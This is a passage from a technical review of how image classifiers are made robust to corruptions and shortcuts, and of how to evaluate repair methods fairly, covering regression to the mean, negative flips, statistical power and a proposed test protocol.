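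More varied training avoided most of the harm. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations. For the last column of the table, they tested each corruption on a network trained with all the others they could apply to the training data. Accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 left-out corruptions and fell by less than a point on the other, brightness. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, but most of the left-out corruptions were similar to ones used in training. For example, the network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle and impulse noise.

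### Shortcuts that grow when another shrinks

Semantic failures can involve a similar trade-off. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset for testing whether a network can tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. They pasted each car onto a background and added another object, such as a fire plug or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, so a network can use either as a shortcut.

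The table shows how many points accuracy falls below its level on the usual mix of pictures when one or both clues are misleading. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The other labelled method is the last-layer retraining introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop: background | Drop: object | Drop: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
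| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last layer, background labels | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer, object labels | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Whenever a method reduced the network's reliance on one shortcut, accuracy fell on images where only the other shortcut was misleading. Accuracy on images where both shortcuts were misleading still improved in every case.

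In 2025, *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcuts in transformers, still described the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, has since worked them out for a simplified linear classifier. In this model, a picture gets the right label if the margin $M$ is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

$s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the real evidence, and each $s_j$ is the strength of a shortcut that the classifier still uses. Suppose the car has strength 2, the background 2.5 and the object 1.5. A city car on a country road next to a fire plug has a margin of $2 + 1.5 - 2.5 = 1$, so the classifier gets it right. If a repair removes the object shortcut, the fire plug no longer offsets the misleading background, so the margin falls to $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ and the classifier gets it wrong.

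The margin still improves in the worst case, where both clues are misleading, rising from −2 to −0.5. This fits the last column of the UrbanCars table. The order of repairs also matters. Removing the background shortcut first would leave a margin of at least $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the classifier would get every combination right even if it kept using the object. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing the strongest shortcuts first requires the fewest repairs.

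Alavi reports the same pattern of gains and losses in deep networks, although these are more complex than the linear model. In simulations of the linear model, altering the shortcut in only half of the training examples produced just 35% of the predicted losses. As with noise, keeping unaltered examples seems to limit the losses, but here it also leaves the classifier partly reliant on the shortcut.

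Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks have learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Overlaying a similar watermark on every validation picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark raises accuracy on cartons, and a larger rise means that a network depends on it more. In a network with a retrained last layer, the rise was 30 points after ordinary retraining and 36 after retraining with style transfer.

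Li and colleagues conclude that reducing the texture shortcut strengthened the watermark shortcut, but the effect they measured on ImageNet was small. The six-point change for the carton class amounts to three images, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.9 points, compared with 25.4 points when the texture shortcut had not been reduced. Many of their other ImageNet effects are similarly small. Their results on UrbanCars are much stronger evidence, but the shortcuts in that dataset are artificial and unusually reliable.

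Last Layer Ensemble reduces several shortcuts together. It trains one last layer for each type of augmentation and another to estimate which type best fits the image, then uses that estimate to weight the layers' predictions. The developer has to know every shortcut in advance and have an augmentation for each, so the method can't address unknown shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones.

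### From synthetic corruptions to real photographs

Almost all of these results come from artificially altered pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether such improvements also help on unaltered photographs from new sources. Its natural test sets include a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, objects in varied scenes, and video frames.

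A network that is better on ordinary ImageNet pictures usually does better on new photographs too, so a higher score alone doesn't show greater robustness. Taori and colleagues subtract the score they would expect from a standard network with the same ordinary accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

$\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new photographs, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the results of standard networks. Suppose standard networks that score 76% on ImageNet usually score 64% on the new photographs, and those that score 78% usually score 66%. If an augmentation raises a network's ImageNet score from 76% to 78% and its score on the new photographs from 64% to 66%, the network has improved, but its effective robustness $\rho$ is still zero.

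Most augmentations and other robustness methods gave no effective robustness on the natural test sets, and robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of it. Positive effective robustness doesn't guarantee a useful network. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a normal ResNet-50.

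*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, reached a conflicting conclusion about whether gains on synthetically altered images carry over to real photographs. Mintun and colleagues propose that both conclusions may be right, because the two studies used different synthetic changes and different photographs. On this view, a gain would carry over only where the synthetic change resembles the real one. They didn't test this on real photographs.

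Some results on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, fit the proposal, though the effects are small. When Li and colleagues retrained a last layer with style transfer, the drop in accuracy on these pictures shrank from 56.2 to 53.2 points. Watermark augmentation, which has no obvious connection with paintings, left the drop at 56.2. Kirichenko and colleagues found that making a network less dependent on backgrounds helped only a little on ImageNet-R, where backgrounds are not the main difference from ImageNet.

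The minimal sample distance is hard to use for choosing an augmentation against real failures, because the formula requires the same picture with and without the corruption, and a photograph taken in fog usually has no fog-free counterpart. Comparing the average features of foggy and clear photographs of the same classes could be a rough substitute, though differences in content would also affect the result.

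### What large pretrained models change

Taori and colleagues found that only more varied training data improved robustness on several kinds of natural test set, and the gains were small and unreliable. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2.

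Pretraining looks better than augmentation in Mintun and colleagues' comparison. A large network pretrained on Instagram pictures had error rates of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, while a ResNet-50 trained with the best augmentation had 41.0% and 48.3%. The pretrained network's advantage was therefore 2.9 percentage points on ImageNet-C and 9.1 on the unfamiliar corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar. Some of this advantage may come from its size, since the ResNet-50 is smaller.

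How a developer adapts a pretrained model also affects which failures remain. Li and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 with and without pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The table lists how many percentage points accuracy dropped on ImageNet-R and on pictures with mismatched backgrounds.

| Training | Drop on ImageNet-R | Drop with mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 50.4 | 5.4 |
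| Pretrained, new last layer | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Pretrained, all weights fine-tuned | 29.6 | 4.4 |

Pretraining greatly reduced the drop on ImageNet-R. Training only a new last layer preserved more of this benefit than fine-tuning all the weights, but it left the model about twice as sensitive to backgrounds as the one trained on ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning removed that extra sensitivity. The larger ViT-L showed the same pattern. A developer who repairs a pretrained model should therefore test for both kinds of failure before choosing which weights to update.

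Pretraining data can also contain the same shortcuts as the smaller dataset. CLIP's accuracy fell by only about four points when Li and colleagues added the watermark to ImageNet, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points. They found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

Tests by Liu, Jiang and colleagues in 2026 showed that newer models still have trouble with everyday corruptions. Training a model to handle one corruption could also make it less robust to others. For example, fine-tuning a large pretrained model on 1,000 foggy pictures could improve its accuracy on fog but remove some of the broader robustness it gained from pretraining.

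## How to tell whether a repair worked

Yu and colleagues score a repair by the share of held-out failures it fixes. One of their tables also lists the original networks, which score 0 on every corruption because the test contains only images that the original network got wrong. Almost any other network will get some of these images right, even if it is no better than the original.

### Why an equally good network scores above zero

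Suppose a developer trains the same network twice from different random weights and tests both copies on 100 images. Both copies get 60 easy images right and 20 hard ones wrong. The other 20 are borderline, and each copy has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The first copy makes about 30 errors, 20 on hard images and 10 on borderline ones. The second copy gets about five of those ten borderline images right, so it "fixes" about 17% of the first copy's failures. It also gets wrong about five borderline images that the first copy got right, so both copies are about 70% accurate.

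This effect is called regression to the mean. Some of the first copy's failures were bad luck, and bad luck mostly doesn't repeat. If $q$ is the chance that a newly trained network labels a given image correctly, the expected score on another network's failures is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-q]}$$

In the example this is $0.05/0.30$, or 17%. It would be zero only if every image were either always right or always wrong.

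*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured how much real networks differ in this way by training ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet. The first network mislabelled 30.24% of the test images and the second 30.29%, but the second mislabelled 6.44% of all images that the first had labelled correctly. Both networks therefore mislabelled the same $30.29 - 6.44 = 23.85\%$ of images, and the second fixed $30.24 - 23.85 = 6.39\%$, which is 21% of the first network's failures, without any repair. The last two columns of the table come from the same subtraction.

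| Second network | First network's error rate | Second network's error rate | New errors, share of all images | Fixes, share of all images | Fixes, share of old failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 21% |
| ResNet-18, kept close to the first | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% | 7% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% | 31% |
| ResNet-18 on iNaturalist, trained again | 40.69% | 41.06% | 7.77% | 7.40% | 18% |

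ResNet-50 is more than four points more accurate than the first ResNet-18, while the retrained ResNet-18 is no more accurate than the first. On the first network's failures alone, ResNet-50 scores 31% and the retrained ResNet-18 scores 21%, so a retrained network can get some old failures right without being more accurate overall. The iNaturalist networks, which classify plants and animals, both started from the same pretrained weights, so shared starting weights don't prevent this effect.

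The second row shows why a developer can't subtract 21 points from every repair score. A second network that stays close to the first changes fewer answers, so it fixes fewer failures by luck. The developer can instead compare the repaired network with a control, a copy of the original network that goes through the same update without the targeted images. The control needs the same starting weights, learning rate and number of training steps as the repaired network.

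Yu and colleagues report no such control. The closest comparison is Cutout, although that network also trained on the 1,000 collected failures. On WideResNet, Cutout fixed 13% of the held-out failures for Gaussian noise and 39% for brightness, while DeepRepair fixed 68% and 62%. The 55-point lead on noise is much too large to be regression to the mean. The lead on brightness is only 23 points, which is much less impressive than the 62% repair rate alone.

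Slices chosen for their low accuracy have the same problem. Xu and colleagues picked the slices of pink and fabric objects for this reason. After the repair, accuracy rose on those slices but stayed the same on objects in front of rocks, which they cite as evidence that SafeFix repairs particular slices. The rocks slice would be a fair comparison only if its accuracy had been about as low before the repair.

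### Counting fixes and new errors

A developer who tests on every corrupted image, including those the original network got right, avoids this selection effect. Lucky fixes and unlucky new errors then roughly cancel, as they do in the first row of the table. Let $a$ be the original accuracy on all the corrupted images, $r$ the share of failures that the repair fixes, and $n$ the share of formerly correct images that become new errors. The accuracy after the repair is

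$$a' = a + r(1-a) - n\,a$$

DeepRepair's result on Gaussian noise shows how much depends on $n$. The original WideResNet classified 25,974 of the 50,000 noisy images correctly (51.9%) and failed on the other 24,026. DeepRepair fixed 67.8% of the held-out failures. If it fixed the collected failures at the same rate, it fixed about 16,290 of them.

| Formerly correct images that become new errors | New errors | Correct after the repair | Accuracy |
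|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 42,264 | 84.5% |
| 5% | 1,299 | 40,965 | 81.9% |
| 20% | 5,195 | 37,069 | 74.1% |

All three repairs would get the same score of 67.8%. New errors matter even more when comparing methods. AugMix fixed 65.6% of the same failures, so DeepRepair fixed about 530 more images. If DeepRepair also made 530 more new errors than AugMix (2% of the formerly correct images), the two would be equally accurate on noisy images.

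Yu and colleagues plot DeepRepair's accuracy on all 50,000 images, and it is clearly higher than the original network's. But they compare DeepRepair with other methods only on failures, so their results don't show which method produces the most accurate classifier overall.

### Reducing new errors

Yan and colleagues call the new errors that an update introduces "negative flips". They argue that these errors do harm even when average accuracy rises, because users see each one as a step backwards and because it can break other software that relies on the classifier. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the same idea to robustness, which an update can also reduce.

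To reduce new errors, Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which produced the second row of their results above. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the new network's class scores $z_{\text{new}}$ differ from the old network's scores $z_{\text{old}}$:

$$J(f_{\text{new}}(x), y) + \lambda\,\big[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\text{old network right on } x)\big]\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_{\text{new}}(x) - z_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

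The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the old network labelled the training image correctly and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the penalty for departing from a correct answer is six times the penalty for departing equally far from a wrong one.

Both parts of the penalty seem necessary. With equal weight on every image, new errors fell from 6.44% to 3.90%. With the penalty only on images the old network got right, they fell to 5.25%. With both parts, they fell to 2.35%. A $\beta$ of 20 was too high, as the error rate rose by about three points and new errors went back up to 6.94%.

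The experiments concern ordinary model updates, not repairs. A developer could add the penalty to a repair, but it might also limit the changes the repair needs. The 7% in the second row doesn't show whether this would happen, because it came from a network that wasn't meant to fix anything.

### A comparison of 16 repair methods

Most figures for repair methods come from the people who invented them. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods under the same conditions, including DeepRepair, Few-Shot Guided Mix, Apricot and Arachne. The study used five datasets, with separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test. It ran each experiment three times and also counted new errors the repairs introduced. One author, Jianjun Zhao, had helped to develop DeepRepair, so the comparison is not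 independent of that method.

The table shows three of their results. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. NeuRecover and I-REPAIR both change selected weights, NeuRecover by comparing the network with earlier versions of itself and I-REPAIR by further training. The shares of all images fixed and I-REPAIR's final accuracy are calculated from the reported figures.

| Repair | Old failures fixed | Fixes, share of all images | New errors, share of all images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
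|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRepair, MNIST | 22.5% | 0.47% | 0.37% | 97.90% | 98.01% |
| NeuRecover, CIFAR-10 | 6.9% | 0.95% | 1.37% | 86.22% | 85.80% |
| I-REPAIR, CIFAR-10 | 19.6% | 2.70% | 7.36% | 86.22% | 81.6% |

On MNIST, DeepRepair fixed about 24 of the 105 failures among the 5,000 test images, or more than a fifth, but it made about 18 or 19 new errors, for a net gain of five images. I-REPAIR fixed nearly three times as many failures as NeuRecover but left the classifier far less accurate.

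Across all methods and datasets, only 11 of 63 repairs fixed more than 5% of failures without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 used methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network, such as DeepRepair. These methods also caused the most new errors on average, 1.94% of test images, although DeepRepair averaged only 0.48%. In general, methods that fixed more failures also caused more new errors.

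The study by You and colleagues provides counts of new errors, which were missing from the original DeepRepair results, but it is a poor test of DeepRepair's intended use. It used failures from ordinary test images and did not test the networks on noise, blur or weather. Ordinary failures may have no common style to transfer, so DeepRepair's modest results in this study don't contradict its results on CIFAR-10-C.

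They also found that they could partly remedy new errors by combining the old network's predictions with those of the repaired one, for instance by averaging their class probabilities. In the example they analyse, Apricot on a dataset of faces, this reduced new errors and kept accuracy fairly high. The drawback is that every image then has to go through two networks.

### Held-out images that share a photograph

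You et al. criticise DeepRepair and Few-Shot Guided Mix for their use of test data. DeepRepair takes its collected and held-out failures from the same test photographs, so the same photograph of a frog can be in the collected set at severity four and in the held-out set at severity five.

The size of the overlap depends on the corruption. If a photograph fails at $k$ severities and the developer collects $m$ of $F$ failures, the chance that one of its held-out versions has another version in the collected set is roughly

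$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{F}\right)^{k-1}$$

For Gaussian noise on WideResNet, $m/F$ is 1,000/24,026, so even a photograph that fails at all five severities has only a 16% chance of overlap. For brightness, which has 5,515 failures, the chance is 55%. Many photographs that fail under brightness changes probably fail at all five severities, since they are hard for the network regardless of brightness.

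This probably didn't inflate DeepRepair's score, because DeepRepair uses the collected failures as styles and never trains on their labels. Cutout, Mixup, CutMix and AugMix did train on the failures, so any benefit from memorising labels would have gone to them. Memorisation may partly explain why Cutout fixed 39% of brightness failures.

Yu and colleagues also kept the version of each original network that scored highest on the test set. This slightly inflates the original network's score, which makes the requirement to preserve clean accuracy harder to meet. In both cases the bias probably works against DeepRepair, but a method that trained on the failures would have benefited from the overlap.

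Repeated photographs also make a test set look larger than it is. If the network gave each photograph the same answer at all five severities, the 50,000 images would contain no more information than 10,000, and the margin of error would be more than twice the usual estimate.

### Slices too small to measure

For a slice of $N$ independent images with accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

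$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 600 images and 90% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.2 percentage points, so the measurement will often be off by a point. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 3,600 images.

A comparison of two networks on the same images can be more precise, because the images on which they agree don't affect it. If the repair fixes $b$ images and makes $c$ new errors, a rough test divides the difference by its standard error:

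$$\frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A result above 2 would be unusual if the two networks were equally good on that slice. SafeFix's net gain of eight red-haired images could come from eight fixes and no new errors, which would give 2.8, a result that chance would rarely produce. It could also come from 20 fixes and 12 new errors, which would give 1.4, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Xu and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

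### Single runs and tuning on the test set

Even a large test set can't show whether a second training run would give the same result, and the figures for DeepRepair and SafeFix include no measure of spread. When You et al. ran DeepRepair three times on MNIST, the share of failures fixed had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. That standard deviation amounts to only five or six images, so the results should vary less on larger sets of failures. Even so, it is a reason not to give much weight to DeepRepair's two-point lead over AugMix on Gaussian noise.

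Choosing settings by their test scores adds a further bias. Suppose a developer tries ten equally accurate settings whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 1.8 points above the true accuracy, and the developer will report that score.

Tuning on the test corruptions also makes a method look more general than it is, because the chosen setting may suit only those corruptions. When Siedel and colleagues added noise to their training images, they partly guarded against this by leaving out every noise type that appears in their corruption test sets.

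### A test protocol

A developer with one failure pattern to repair can avoid most of these problems by planning the test before training anything.

1. **Separate the base images.** Divide the photographs into three groups before corrupting any of them. Use the first group to collect failures, the second to choose settings, and the third only for the final test. All versions of a photograph stay in the same group. For failures from real use, also collect and label a random sample of images from the same conditions, whether or not the classifier gets them right.

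2. **Train two controls.** The first goes through the same update without any added images or styles. The second uses the same method with unrelated material, for example paintings in place of failure styles, or edited pictures of a hair colour the classifier already handles well. Suppose the first control fixes 15% of failures, the second 60% and the repaired network 62%. The method then works, but the collected failures contributed at most two points.

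3. **Count fixes and new errors.** Compare each network with the original on all the test images, both clean and corrupted, and report the two counts separately. Break them down by class and by any slice large enough to measure.

4. **Test other corruptions.** Include some that resemble the repaired one and some chosen to be dissimilar, and don't use any of them to choose settings. New errors on these images count against the repair too.

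5. **Repeat the whole procedure.** Draw a new set of collected failures and use new random settings each time, for the controls as well as the repair. If each method's results have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a lead of one point would mean little.
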